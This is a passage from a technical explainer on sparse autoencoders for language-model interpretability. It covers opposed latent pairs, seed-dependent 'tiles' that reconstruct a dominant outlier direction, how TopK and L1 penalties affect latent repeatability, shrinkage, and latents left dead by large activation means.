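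| Signal x | Latents | Best bias | Average latent value | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, equally often | One | −2 | 2.0 | 80% of tokens |
| −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, equally often | Two, opposed | 0 | 1.2 | 40% each |
| 0 on 80% of tokens, 10 on 20% | One | 0 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 0 on 80% of tokens, 10 on 20% | Two, opposed | 0 | 2.0 | 20% and never |

The pair of opposed latents lowers the sparsity penalty for the dense signal but not for the sparse one. If x is at its lowest value on more than half of the tokens, that value is also the median. The bias sits at the median, so x never falls below it and the second latent would never be active. Otherwise, two opposed latents are optimal. Dorrell confirmed the threshold of one half in simulations. Neither latent in a pair can be active on more than half of the tokens, because each covers one side of the median. This fits the finding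 that dense latents are rarely, if ever, active on more than 50% of tokens.

Dorrell proves that, for data on a line, a small cluster of very large values doesn't need its own latent. An optimal solution never requires more than two latents, however far away some of the values are. A latent that points from the bias towards the cluster can reconstruct every value on that side. The latent's penalty is the value's distance from the bias, and splitting that distance between two latents with the same direction wouldn't reduce the penalty.

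The same reasoning extends to vectors. For small λ, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. If two latents with different directions are active on the same token, a single latent pointing from the bias to that token would have a lower penalty, because a straight line is shorter than a path that bends. With enough latents available, the optimal SAE therefore uses one latent for each ray from the bias that contains data. It uses no latent for tokens within a distance λ of the bias. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on cross-shaped data, and only four became active, one for each arm.

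This theory predicts that the tokens with massive activations in a given model should need only one latent, because their activation vectors all lie close to one ray. If an outlier dimension varies between 49 and 51, the bias can absorb the 50, but the remaining variation is dense and should need an opposed pair of latents, provided that it's large enough to be worth reconstructing.

Opposed pairs are necessary only because ordinary latents can't be negative. A latent that can take either sign covers both sides of the bias by itself. For the dense signal in the table, it would range from −2 to 2 with an average magnitude of 1.2, the same as the pair's, and would use one fewer dictionary entry. According to Dorrell, the pairs disappear in SAEs with AbsoluteTopK, which allows negative latents. An opposed pair may therefore be two latents that the SAE needs to describe a single quantity that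 rises and falls, so it is not evidence that the model has two opposite features.

Dorrell's proof doesn't apply directly to the SAEs in which Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found pairs, because it assumes an L1 penalty and a perfect encoder, while those SAEs used TopK or JumpReLU. TopK doesn't penalize a latent's size, so moving the bias to the median doesn't by itself reduce any penalty. A pair probably still helps because, with the bias in the middle of the range, the SAE can leave both latents at zero when x is near the middle. This adds little error and frees a place for another latent. With the bias at one end, leaving the latent at zero would cause a large error on most tokens.

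### How tiles reconstruct a dominant direction

The prediction that an SAE will represent a massive activation with one latent often fails for TopK SAEs, because TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large they are. Delisle and Tan show how this lets several poorly aligned latents take the place of one.

Let v be a unit vector along the dominant direction, and suppose that a token's activation is exactly av. A single latent with direction v and value a would reconstruct it. But one can also choose any unit vector u at right angles to v, and any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and use two latents with the directions

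d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If both latents have the value a / (2 cos θ), their components along v add up to a and their components along u cancel.

With a = 100 and θ = 60°, cos θ is 0.5 and sin θ is about 0.87. Each latent has the value 100 and contributes 50 along v. One also contributes about 87 along u and the other about −87, which cancel. The sum is exactly 100v, so the reconstruction error is zero, the same as with a single aligned latent.

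The difference appears when someone removes a latent to test its effect. The errors are squared distances.

| Latents removed | Error along v | Error along u | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
| Both | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Removing one latent leaves half of the signal along v and adds an error of 7,500 along u, a direction in which the original activation had no component. The total error is the same as when both latents are removed. At larger angles, removing one leaves a larger error than removing both. If cos θ is 0.1 (an angle of about 84°), each latent needs a value of 500. Removing one then leaves an error of about 247,500 along u, while removing both leaves a total error of 10,000.

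TopK does not favor any choice of u or θ over another. A second SAE that uses a direction u′ perpendicular to both v and u reconstructs the activation equally well, but its latents have a cosine similarity of only cos²θ, or 0.25 in this example, with those of the first. That is far below the 0.7 that Delisle and Tan require to match latents from different training runs. They prove that infinitely many such exact solutions exist and that two of them can have latents with similarities arbitrarily close to zero. The proof requires only two active latents per token and a dictionary of at least four, because activations along −v require two more latents with reversed directions.

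An L1 penalty would break the tie in favor of a single aligned latent, because its value would be 100, while the values of the two latents sum to 200.

### How many tiles real autoencoders have

Delisle and Tan looked for tiles in practice by training TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and at most 64 latents could be active on each token. They measured each latent's alignment with PC1 as the squared cosine between the two directions, then checked how often latents with similar alignment recurred in SAEs trained from other random seeds.

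Latents with an alignment below 0.01 recurred across runs at the normal rate for the whole dictionary. In a band that started at 0.01 or 0.03, depending on the model, at most 2.6% of latents had a match in another run. The latents in this band are the tiles, and each model had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of its live latents. An alignment of 0.01 corresponds to a cosine of 0.1, so some tiles are almost at right angles to the direction they help to reconstruct.

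A few latents, which Delisle and Tan call canonical, had an alignment of at least 0.6, and each recurred in every run. Four of the ten SAEs had one, the SAE for Gemma-2-2B had two, and the other five had none. The two in Gemma may be the same structure as the opposed pair that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found along PC1 in that model, though Delisle and Tan don't report whether theirs point in opposite directions.

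It makes sense that only highly aligned latents recur. If two latents have the same alignment with PC1 and their other components are unrelated, their cosine similarity equals that alignment. An alignment of 0.05 therefore contributes almost nothing to the match, while 0.7 is enough by itself to reach the threshold.

In GPT-2, the number of tiles depended more on the number of latents allowed per token than on the size of the dictionary. These are medians over ten training runs:

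| Change to the GPT-2 SAE | Tiles |
|---|---|
| None (64 active latents) | 65 |
| Half as many latents in the dictionary | 65.5 |
| Twice as many latents in the dictionary | 64 |
| 32 active latents | 35 |
| 128 active latents | 70.5 |
| One latent starts out aligned with PC1 | 1 |

When the limit is 32 or 64, the number of tiles is about equal to the limit. Raising the limit to 128 barely increases the number, so tiles don't simply fill all the available places.

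The initialization may explain much of this. Delisle and Tan start the encoder and decoder with the same random directions. In GPT-2, a random direction has a typical cosine with PC1 of only about 0.04. But on a token that lies along PC1, TopK selects the 64 best-aligned latents out of 3,072. By a rough calculation, these latents reconstruct about half of the token's component along PC1 before training starts. Training then only has to strengthen them slightly and make their other components cancel, which is a much smaller change than aligning one latent with PC1. Delisle and Tan didn't test this explanation directly.

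Their last variation is consistent with this. When one latent started out aligned with PC1 and could then move freely, the median number of tiles fell to one. But the SAE didn't improve overall. The unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5%, and fewer latents stayed alive.

All of these counts come from one group, and nobody has yet replicated them. The SAEs were also small by current standards, with at most 32,768 latents and five million training tokens.

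### Evidence that tiles cancel

The construction with two latents shows only that tiling is possible. If trained SAEs work this way, the parts of their latents that point away from PC1 should largely cancel. To measure this, Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 component from each latent's contribution, added up the squared lengths of the remainders, and divided by the squared length of the remainders' vector sum. Unrelated contributions give a ratio near 1, and contributions that cancel give a larger one. In the example with a = 100, the two remainders cancel completely, so the ratio would be infinite.

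For randomly chosen latents, the ratio was between 0.89 and 0.99. For latents aligned with PC1, it ranged from 1.93 in Gemma-2-9B to 456.6 in Qwen-2.5-7B, so in Qwen more than 99% of the off-axis contributions cancelled. The aligned group is wider than the tiles alone, because it includes every latent whose alignment was more than five times the median (141 latents in Qwen and 352 in Gemma-2-9B).

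In a second test, Delisle and Tan removed latents from the reconstruction and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. They chose the 50 latents whose individual removal raised the loss most. Tiles dominate this ranking in the most affected models. For each latent, they removed its whole contribution, only the part along PC1, or only the off-axis part. The results for Qwen are in nats per prediction, the usual unit of loss.

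| The same 50 latents in Qwen-2.5-7B | Whole contribution | Part along PC1 | Off-axis part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed one at a time, effects added up | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
| Removed all at once | 5.65 | 4.43 | 1.98 |

Nearly all of the damage from removing one latent at a time came from the off-axis part, but when all 50 were removed together, the part along PC1 mattered most. This matches the construction, where removing one of the two latents leaves an uncancelled off-axis error and removing both leaves none. The joint test was run at a different numerical precision, but that is unlikely to account for such a large reversal. In GPT-2, removing only the off-axis part of each latent, one latent at a time, did 97.5% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

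The reversal is clearer in some models than in others. When Delisle and Tan removed the wider group of aligned latents together, removing the part along PC1 did more damage than removing the off-axis part in Llama-3.1-8B and both larger Pythia models, but less in GPT-2 and both Gemma models. In GPT-2 that group had 455 latents, many of which probably represent other things as well.

Once in place, the rest of the dictionary also limits how tiles can vary. Delisle and Tan tried 40 times to retrain only the aligned latents from new random starting points in eight models. No attempt came within 1% of the original's reconstruction error after the same number of steps. The proof that there are infinitely many solutions covers a dominant direction in isolation. In a trained SAE, the other latents have adapted to one particular set of tiles, and a different set may fit them less well.

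### What tiles cost

Tiles take up places that other latents could use. Delisle and Tan counted the active latents with an alignment of at least 0.01 for tokens with very large activations and, separately, for ordinary tokens. The last row of the table is an estimate based on their figures.

| | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens with very large activations | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
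| Aligned latents active on those tokens, out of 64 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| Aligned latents active on ordinary tokens | 2.9 | 1.3 | 26.9 |
| Average share of tokens on which an aligned latent is active | 5.5% | 4.4% | 26% |

On a token with massive activations, about 63 of the SAE's 64 active latents therefore help to reconstruct a single direction, which leaves about one for everything else. This makes the rest of the reconstruction less accurate. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the activations before training the SAE, the squared error outside PC1 on these tokens fell by 57% in GPT-2 and by 88% in Qwen.

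Error also fell on ordinary tokens. The reduction per token was much smaller, but these tokens are so numerous that they account for 84% of the total reduction in GPT-2 and 53% in Pythia. In Qwen their share was 33%, although aligned latents take up more than 40% of the places on its ordinary tokens. Qwen's dominant direction isn't confined to the first token, but Llama-3.1-8B's almost entirely is, and Delisle and Tan found 62 tiles in that model that were active almost only at that position.

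Density is an unreliable way to find tiles, as the last row shows. The average aligned latent is dense by the usual 10% definition in Qwen, but not in GPT-2 or Pythia. A filter that discards dense latents would catch many of the tiles in Qwen but miss most of those in the other two models. It would also discard latents that track position or the next token's initial letter.

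## Does the choice of sparsity penalty change what the autoencoder learns?

Yes, and the change is largest among the latents that matter most to the model's predictions. Two TopK SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds often share hardly any of these latents, because each uses its own set of latents to reconstruct the dominant direction. Adding a weak L1 penalty makes nearly all of the most important latents recur across runs. But the penalty doesn't remove the outlier, and the SAE still uses more than one latent to reconstruct the dominant direction.

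### The reconstruction with the smallest sum

Delisle and Tan prove that the values of the active latents can't add up to less than the length of the vector they reconstruct. Suppose

x = Σ zⱼdⱼ

where each value zⱼ is zero or positive and each direction dⱼ has unit length. Let e be the unit vector that points along x. The length of x is its dot product with e, so

‖x‖ = e·x = Σ zⱼ(e·dⱼ) ≤ Σ zⱼ

The last step holds because the dot product of two unit vectors is at most 1. It equals 1 only when the vectors are identical, so the two sides are equal only if every active latent points in the same direction as x.

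Two tiles at 60° to the dominant direction have a sum of twice this minimum, and many real tiles are at larger angles. A latent whose alignment (squared cosine) with PC1 is 0.05 has a cosine of about 0.22, so a reconstruction made only of such latents has a sum about 4.5 times the minimum. L1 therefore favours a single aligned latent, while TopK favours neither reconstruction as long as both fit within its limit.

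The proof covers a token's whole vector, not just the part along PC1. Suppose a token has a component of 5 along PC1 and 12 along a direction at right angles to it. With one latent for each direction, the values add up to 17. A single latent that points along the token's vector needs a value of only 13, and its alignment with PC1 is 25/169, or about 0.15. If many tokens combine the two directions in this proportion, L1 favours the single latent, even if the model uses the two directions for different purposes.

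### A weak L1 term on top of TopK

To test whether the lack of a penalty on activation size causes the instability, Delisle and Tan kept TopK's limit of 64 active latents and added β‖z‖₁ to the loss. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of GPT-2 from five seeds at each of four values of β, using the same data in the same order. They again ranked latents by how much removing each one raised the model's prediction loss. In the table, sharing is the percentage of latents with a match in another seed's SAE, at the same cosine threshold of 0.7. Content FVU is the fraction of the variance outside PC1 that the SAE leaves unexplained.

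| β | Sharing, 50 most important | Sharing, whole dictionary | L0 | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.00 | 13.94% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 63.97 | 13.89% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.80 | 13.87% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.47 | 13.87% |

Without the added L1 penalty, about 3 of the 50 most important latents had a match in another run. At β = 0.3, about 47 did, while L0 and content FVU changed by less than 1%. Penalising seed-specific latents should have increased the error if a good reconstruction required them, but it didn't. The added penalty is also weak. A ReLU SAE on the same layer, which relies on L1 alone for sparsity, needed a coefficient of about 5, roughly seventeen times as large, to bring L0 down to 49.

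A second sweep, on Pythia-1.4B, compared only two seeds but went up to much stronger penalties.

| β | Sharing, 50 most important | Sharing, whole dictionary | L0 | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 62.5% | 64.0 | 22.8% |
| 0.01 | 16% | 63.5% | 64.0 | 22.7% |
| 0.03 | 46% | 63.8% | 63.7 | 22.7% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 67.5% | 62.9 | 22.7% |
| 1 | 98% | 79.4% | 62.3 | 23.4% |
| 3 | 100% | 87.6% | 49.7 | 27.3% |
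| 10 | 98% | 92.8% | 8.4 | 53.5% |

The penalty has no clear effect below β = 0.01. At β = 3, the average number of active latents falls well below 64, so L1 rather than TopK mainly determines sparsity. At β = 10, the SAE leaves more than half of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, but comparing the total error with the content error shows that it still explains about 99.9% of the variance along PC1.

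The same pattern was more extreme on GPT-2, where β = 0.3 made the SAE collapse in a separate experiment with ten seeds. Only 53 latents stayed alive, an average of 0.05 were active per token, and content FVU was 100%. But total FVU was only 4.6%, so the SAE was reconstructing PC1 and practically nothing else. These runs also scaled down large gradients during training, which may have contributed to the collapse, but either way 0.3 is not a safe setting in general. In both models, the ordinary latents disappeared first and the dominant direction survived, as we would expect from soft thresholding.

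### Five ways of enforcing sparsity

Delisle and Tan also compared five kinds of SAE on eight models. ReLU SAEs with L1 penalise the size of a latent's value, Gated SAEs do so only in part, and TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs do not. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others, and the form of JumpReLU used here resets its thresholds on a schedule. The first column of figures gives the percentage of sharing across the whole TopK dictionary for comparison, and the others give the percentage among the 50 most important latents.

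| Model | Whole dictionary, TopK | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU + L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.4 | 6.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.2 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 |
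| Gemma-2-2B | 58.0 | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 95.0 |

In the first six models, where PC1 holds at least 93% of the variance, the most important latents recur less often than the dictionary as a whole for all three methods without a penalty on size. With ReLU and L1, the most important latents recur at least 95% of the time in every model. The ReLU SAEs had between 49 and 74 active latents per token, so the comparison wasn't quite even, but a repeat with 58 to 63 gave almost the same result. In the two Gemma models, PC1 is less dominant and no method has this problem.

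The Gated results range from 11% to 99%. The design comes from *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), and it separates the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its value:

g = W(x − b) + b_g

z = ReLU(s ⊙ W(x − b) + b_m) where g > 0, and 0 elsewhere

The gate g determines which latents are active, and the learned scales s and offsets b_m help set their values. The L1 penalty applies to the positive part of g, so its gradient reaches W and b_g but not s or b_m. A latent can have a gate value of 1 and a value of 500 in the reconstruction, and the penalty applies only to the 1. Poorly aligned tiles need such large values, so this form of L1 does little to discourage them. Another loss term makes the gate values reconstruct x as well, which stops them from shrinking towards zero,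 but it doesn't train s, b_m or the decoder.

Delisle and Tan tested this explanation on GPT-2 by also penalising the final values z. At β = 0.3, sharing among the top 50 rose from 11% to 98%, and content FVU fell from 15.7% to 14.6%. At β = 0.1, they restricted which parameters the new penalty could change. Sharing reached 92% when it could change all of them and 89% when it could change only s and b_m, but stayed at 10% when it could change only W. The missing gradient therefore explains the poor result on GPT-2.

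The missing gradient explains less about the other models, since it is also missing in Llama-3.1-8B, where sharing was 99%. Sharing also depends on the strength of the gate penalty. In Pythia-6.9B, raising the penalty's coefficient from 7 to 8 increased sharing from 15% to 77%. In Qwen, one of the three Gated runs failed outright. A single Gated figure in the table is therefore weak evidence about the method.

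### L1 also helps where there is no dominant direction

The stability of L1 can't come entirely from its effect on PC1. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from GPT-2's activations before training, raising β from 0 to 0.3 still increased top-50 sharing from 66% to 95% and dictionary-wide sharing from 44% to 58%.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found similar evidence earlier, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed, matched the latents to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared, compared with 30% for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents occurred in only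 one run. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

Paulo and Belrose also compared activation functions on GPT-2 and found that SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Delisle and Tan likewise found more dictionary-wide sharing for ReLU with L1 than for TopK in all eight models. For Gated SAEs, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap than for TopK, while Delisle and Tan found less in seven of the eight models. Either result may be specific to its set-up, because the groups used different dictionary sizes, training data and matching rules, and Gated SAEs are sensitive to their settings.

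### Starting one latent on PC1

Initialization, as well as the penalty, can determine which latents reconstruct the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan initialized one latent to PC1 in GPT-2, the tiles almost disappeared and sharing among the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 68%. So TopK training can preserve a single aligned latent, but it rarely reaches that solution from a random start.

The number of live latents fell by about a quarter, from 2,864 to 2,106. That loss could explain much of the rise in content FVU to 16.5%, because an SAE with half the dictionary and about 1,530 live latents had a content FVU of 17.6%. Fixing the latent on PC1 throughout training raised content FVU further, to 17.4%, with 1,879 live latents. A weak L1 term avoided this trade-off in the five-seed sweep, and it doesn't require identifying PC1 beforehand.

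### The partly aligned latents multiply

A breakdown of the GPT-2 sweep by alignment with PC1 shows that L1 did not replace the tiles with one clean latent, despite the rise from 6.4% to 94.9%. Here, "partly aligned" means an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3, and "unaligned" means one below 0.01.

| β | Partly aligned latents per SAE | Sharing among them | Their share of the top 50 | Sharing among unaligned latents |
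|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 2.7% | 93.6% | 46.7% |
| 0.03 | 97 | 25.9% | 93.2% | 48.6% |
| 0.1 | 461 | 63.3% | 80.0% | 49.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,307 | 71.7% | 72.8% | 46.3% |

The number of partly aligned latents grew twentyfold, to more than two fifths of the dictionary. They still filled nearly three quarters of the top 50, but they became repeatable. The number of latents with an alignment of 0.3 or more rose only from about 2 to about 10.

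This is compatible with the proof, which favours a single aligned latent only for a token whose activation lies entirely along PC1. Most tokens also have other components, and for these the smallest sum comes from a slanted latent like the one in the example with 5 and 12. The new latents may well be slanted in this way, each combining some ordinary content with the amount of PC1 that usually accompanies it.

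The parts of their directions outside PC1 support this reading. Two latents whose alignments with PC1 are below 0.3 can't match at 0.7 through PC1 alone. Delisle and Tan matched the top-50 latents across two seeds and removed PC1 from both directions. The average cosine between the remaining parts rose from 0.165 without the penalty to 0.831 at β = 0.3. These latents therefore have much the same off-axis part with either seed, whereas that of an ordinary tile depends mostly on the seed. The measurements of tile cancellation come from SAEs without the added penalty, so it isn't clear how much the new latents still cancel one another.

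Most of the top 50 latents in such an SAE therefore still contain part of the outlier. Removing one of these latents changes the amount of PC1 in the reconstruction, along with whatever else the latent represents.

### Does repeatability show that a latent is real?

One reason to prefer latents that recur across seeds is that the language model is the same in every run, so a latent that depends on the seed can't be determined by the model alone. Paulo and Belrose also found that latents recurring across more seeds were easier to interpret on average. They had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description predicted the texts on which the latent was active.

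Yet some latents that occurred in only one of the two runs scored highly on the same test. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87 out of 1, although its nearest counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. If a model has more features than the SAE has latents, each run may learn a different subset of those features, and a genuine feature can be missing from most runs.

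A latent can also recur across runs without being a feature of the model, because the runs share their data and training objective as well as the model. If mixing two features in a particular way lowers the loss, every seed can learn that mixture. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that when an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, and some of those features are correlated, the SAE merges parts of the correlated features. They attribute this to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty, so switching from TopK to L1 wouldn't by itself prevent it.

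Sparsity can also distort latents through feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The "lion" latent may come to include the direction of the L latent, which then stays inactive on "lion". *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* argues analytically that sparsity leads to this in a simplified SAE. L1 encourages absorption because the combined latent has a smaller activation than the sum of the two separate ones. TopK can encourage it too, because the combined latent takes up one of the k places instead of two.

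At β = 10, the strongest penalty on Pythia-1.4B, almost 93% of the dictionary recurred, more than at any weaker setting, but the SAE no longer explained most of the variance outside PC1. A high sharing rate can be misleading because it is easier to reach when an SAE learns less. Shared starting weights can also raise the rate. According to Paulo and Belrose, the developers of Gemma Scope told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed, which probably inflates the similarities other researchers have found between its layers.

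Repeatability is good evidence that a latent isn't an accident of the seed. The sweeps show that the top-ranked latents under L1 aren't such accidents, but they can't show whether each one is a feature the model uses or a mixture that the penalty favours.

### Shrinkage, and the move away from L1

By the time these results appeared, many researchers had already stopped using L1 as the main source of sparsity, for a different reason. An L1 penalty shrinks the values of active latents by the constant amount that soft thresholding subtracts. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the size of the effect for a single feature. When the loss is the squared error divided by the number of coordinates d, plus c times the sum of latent values, the SAE learns a value that is too low by

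cd/2

With their settings, c = 0.002 and d = 512, this comes to about 0.5.

In the first five layers of Pythia-70M, the SAEs' reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the length of the original activations, compared with 99.5% in the last layer. Wright and Sharkey then gave each latent a learned scale and retrained the scales and the decoder without the penalty, leaving the encoder fixed so that the same latents stayed active. This reduced the squared error by about 9% and cut the increase in perplexity from using the reconstructions by 24%. Adjusting only the scales gave reductions of 6% and 16%. As the formula predicts, weaker latents needed proportionally more correction. But latents that were active more often also needed proportionally more, which the formula doesn't predict, so the formula can't be the full explanation.

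Gated SAEs were another response to shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues applied L1 only to the gate so that it would no longer pull down the values. On a one-layer model, the reconstructions had the right length, while those of ordinary L1 SAEs were too short and became shorter as the penalty grew. Gated SAEs also needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. By this measure, keeping the penalty's gradient away from the values was an improvement, but the lack of that gradient also let the tiles of GPT-2 vary from seed to seed.

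TopK removes the penalty altogether. In their work on scaling SAEs, Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then adjusting only the latents' values to minimise reconstruction error. The values tended to rise in ReLU SAEs, a sign of shrinkage, but not in TopK SAEs. The adjustment closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two, so shrinkage explained only part of the ReLU SAEs' higher error. TopK also lets researchers set L0 directly, without tuning a coefficient.

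There were early signs that penalising large values might be useful after all. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a penalty based on the tanh function, which acts like L1 on small values but levels off for large ones, so it barely shrinks them. The SAEs reconstructed more of the model's performance at a given L0. They also had many more high-frequency latents, some active on over 10% of tokens, and were much harder to interpret. Changing the penalty's settings didn't help, and Anthropic set the idea aside. One of its tentative explanations was that L1 might need to act on strongly active latents to work well. (An informal experiment on GPT-2 with another levelling penalty, a/(a + ε) for a latent value a, produced seven latents active on more than 20% of tokens where its L1 reference had none. Several of them tracked a token's position, so some of the extra dense latents may have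 been legitimate.)

Since then, most of the work discussed here has used methods that don't penalise activation size. In early 2025 Paulo and Belrose called TopK state of the art, and the studies of dense latents in 2025 and of tiles in 2026 relied mainly on TopK and JumpReLU. These papers are not a survey of practice, but they suggest that researchers have valued reconstruction quality and easy control of L0 more than agreement between seeds.

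Combining the two penalties may reduce the trade-off between them. If TopK sets the number of active latents, L1 only has to discourage needlessly large values, which a small coefficient can do. Shrinkage is proportional to the coefficient, so on GPT-2 a β of 0.3 should shrink latents about a seventeenth as much as the ReLU SAE's penalty did. The evidence comes from one group and two models, with dictionaries of at most 8,192 latents, and nobody has replicated the results yet. The right β also depends on the scale of the activations. The collapse in the ten-seed experiment is a reason to check content FVU before trusting a high sharing rate.

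## When do outliers leave autoencoder latents dead?

A dead latent never activates, so it takes up a place in the dictionary but contributes nothing to the reconstruction. Outlier dimensions can leave most of a dictionary dead before training begins, because they add a large constant to every activation vector. Subtracting that constant before training prevents the problem. The problem is worst in protein, genomic and vision models. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tested.

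### Dead before training starts

An SAE computes each latent from w·(x − b), where w is the latent's row of the encoder and b is the bias. Before training, b is zero and w points in a random direction. If μ is the mean activation vector, the latent's input is

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the text. Suppose one coordinate is always near 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of +0.01 on the large coordinate adds 10 to a latent's input on every token, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10. The other coordinates typically change the input by about 1, so it stays positive for a latent with the positive weight and negative for a latent with the negative weight.

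Simon and colleagues calculate how many latents this affects. When w is a random unit vector in d dimensions, w·μ is roughly normally distributed across latents, with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. The varying part has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d across tokens. In N samples its largest value is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 samples, C is about 4.26. A latent is dead under ReLU if w·μ is below −C‖σ‖/√d, because then no token brings its input above zero. The share of such latents is

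Φ(−C/γ)

where γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, as before. The number of dimensions cancels out.

Under TopK, a latent must also rank among the k largest of n on at least one token. When γ is large, the constant parts determine the ranking and the same latents come out on top every time. The threshold is then the value of w·μ that only k latents exceed, which is t_k‖μ‖/√d with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). The dead share becomes approximately

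Φ(t_k − C/γ)

For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 15, C/γ is 0.28, so the formulas give a dead share of Φ(−0.28), or 39%, for ReLU and Φ(2.14), or 98%, for TopK. The 98% includes the 39% that are dead under ReLU, and the other 59% are positive on some tokens but never rank in the top 64.

| γ | Dead under ReLU | Dead under TopK (k = 64, n = 8,192) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
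| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |
| Limit | 50% | 99.2% |

At the limit, the half of the latents that point away from the mean are dead under ReLU, and TopK selects the same 64 latents on every token.

### How well γ predicts death

Simon and colleagues measured γ and the share of latents dead at initialisation in 454 layers from 19 models. With nothing fitted to the data, the rank correlation between the two was 0.82 under ReLU and 0.89 under TopK. These correlations show that γ ranks the layers roughly correctly by their share of dead latents, but not that it predicts the exact percentages. Layers from the same model also aren't independent tests.

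When the ReLU formula is wrong, it usually predicts too many dead latents. In layer 29 of ESM3, a protein model, the largest varying part was typically 8 standard deviations rather than 4.3, so it activated latents that the formula predicts to be dead. High kurtosis, a common sign of outliers, is therefore associated with fewer dead latents at a given γ.

### Why training revives them so slowly

A dead latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it can revive only if other parameters change. In synthetic data with γ = 20, latents that were positive but too small to be in the top k revived within about 200,000 steps. The active latents first grew to reconstruct the mean and then shrank, which let others into the top k.

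Latents whose input is always negative stay dead until b approaches μ. When Simon and colleagues froze b, these latents never revived. When they trained b, it moved about 99% of the way to μ within 200,000 steps for γ up to 5. After 2 million steps, it had moved only about 90% of the way at γ = 20, and 50–70% at γ of 30 or more, with 75–90% of latents still dead.

The bias moves slowly for two reasons. The gradient on an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, so it grows with the size of the mean, but the gradient on the bias isn't multiplied by the input. The active latents also learn to reconstruct the mean before the bias does, which removes most of the error that would have moved the bias. With all other parameters frozen, the bias covered 99% of the distance in about 120,000 steps, compared with 87% after a million steps of ordinary training.

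Recovery therefore depends on the absolute size of the mean, which γ doesn't measure. One layer of ESM3 and one of AlphaFold3, which predicts molecular structures, both had γ near 15 and started with about 98% of latents dead. After the same amount of training, ESM3's share had fallen to 83%, while AlphaFold3's was still 98%. Elsewhere the paper gives 72% for AlphaFold3 after training, presumably from a different run. The mean vector's length was about 500 in ESM3 and 80,000 in AlphaFold3. An optimiser such as Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a learning rate of 0.001, 100,000 steps would move a bias coordinate by at most about 100.

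### What AuxK does

The usual remedy for dead latents is AuxK, an auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. AuxK can't directly revive a latent whose input is always negative, because the auxiliary reconstruction also passes through ReLU. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes the same limitation and replaces that ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which lets some gradient through for negative inputs. The leaky ReLU restored a gradient in a small synthetic check, but the check didn't show whether it revives latents when γ is high.

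AuxK didn't speed up the bias either. Simon and colleagues found that it helps by preventing new deaths, which occur when some active latents fall below zero as the mean-reconstructing latents shrink. At γ = 20, these deaths cancelled about half of the revivals without AuxK, and AuxK prevented nearly all of these deaths. At γ = 30, the deaths cancelled almost all the revivals, with or without AuxK.

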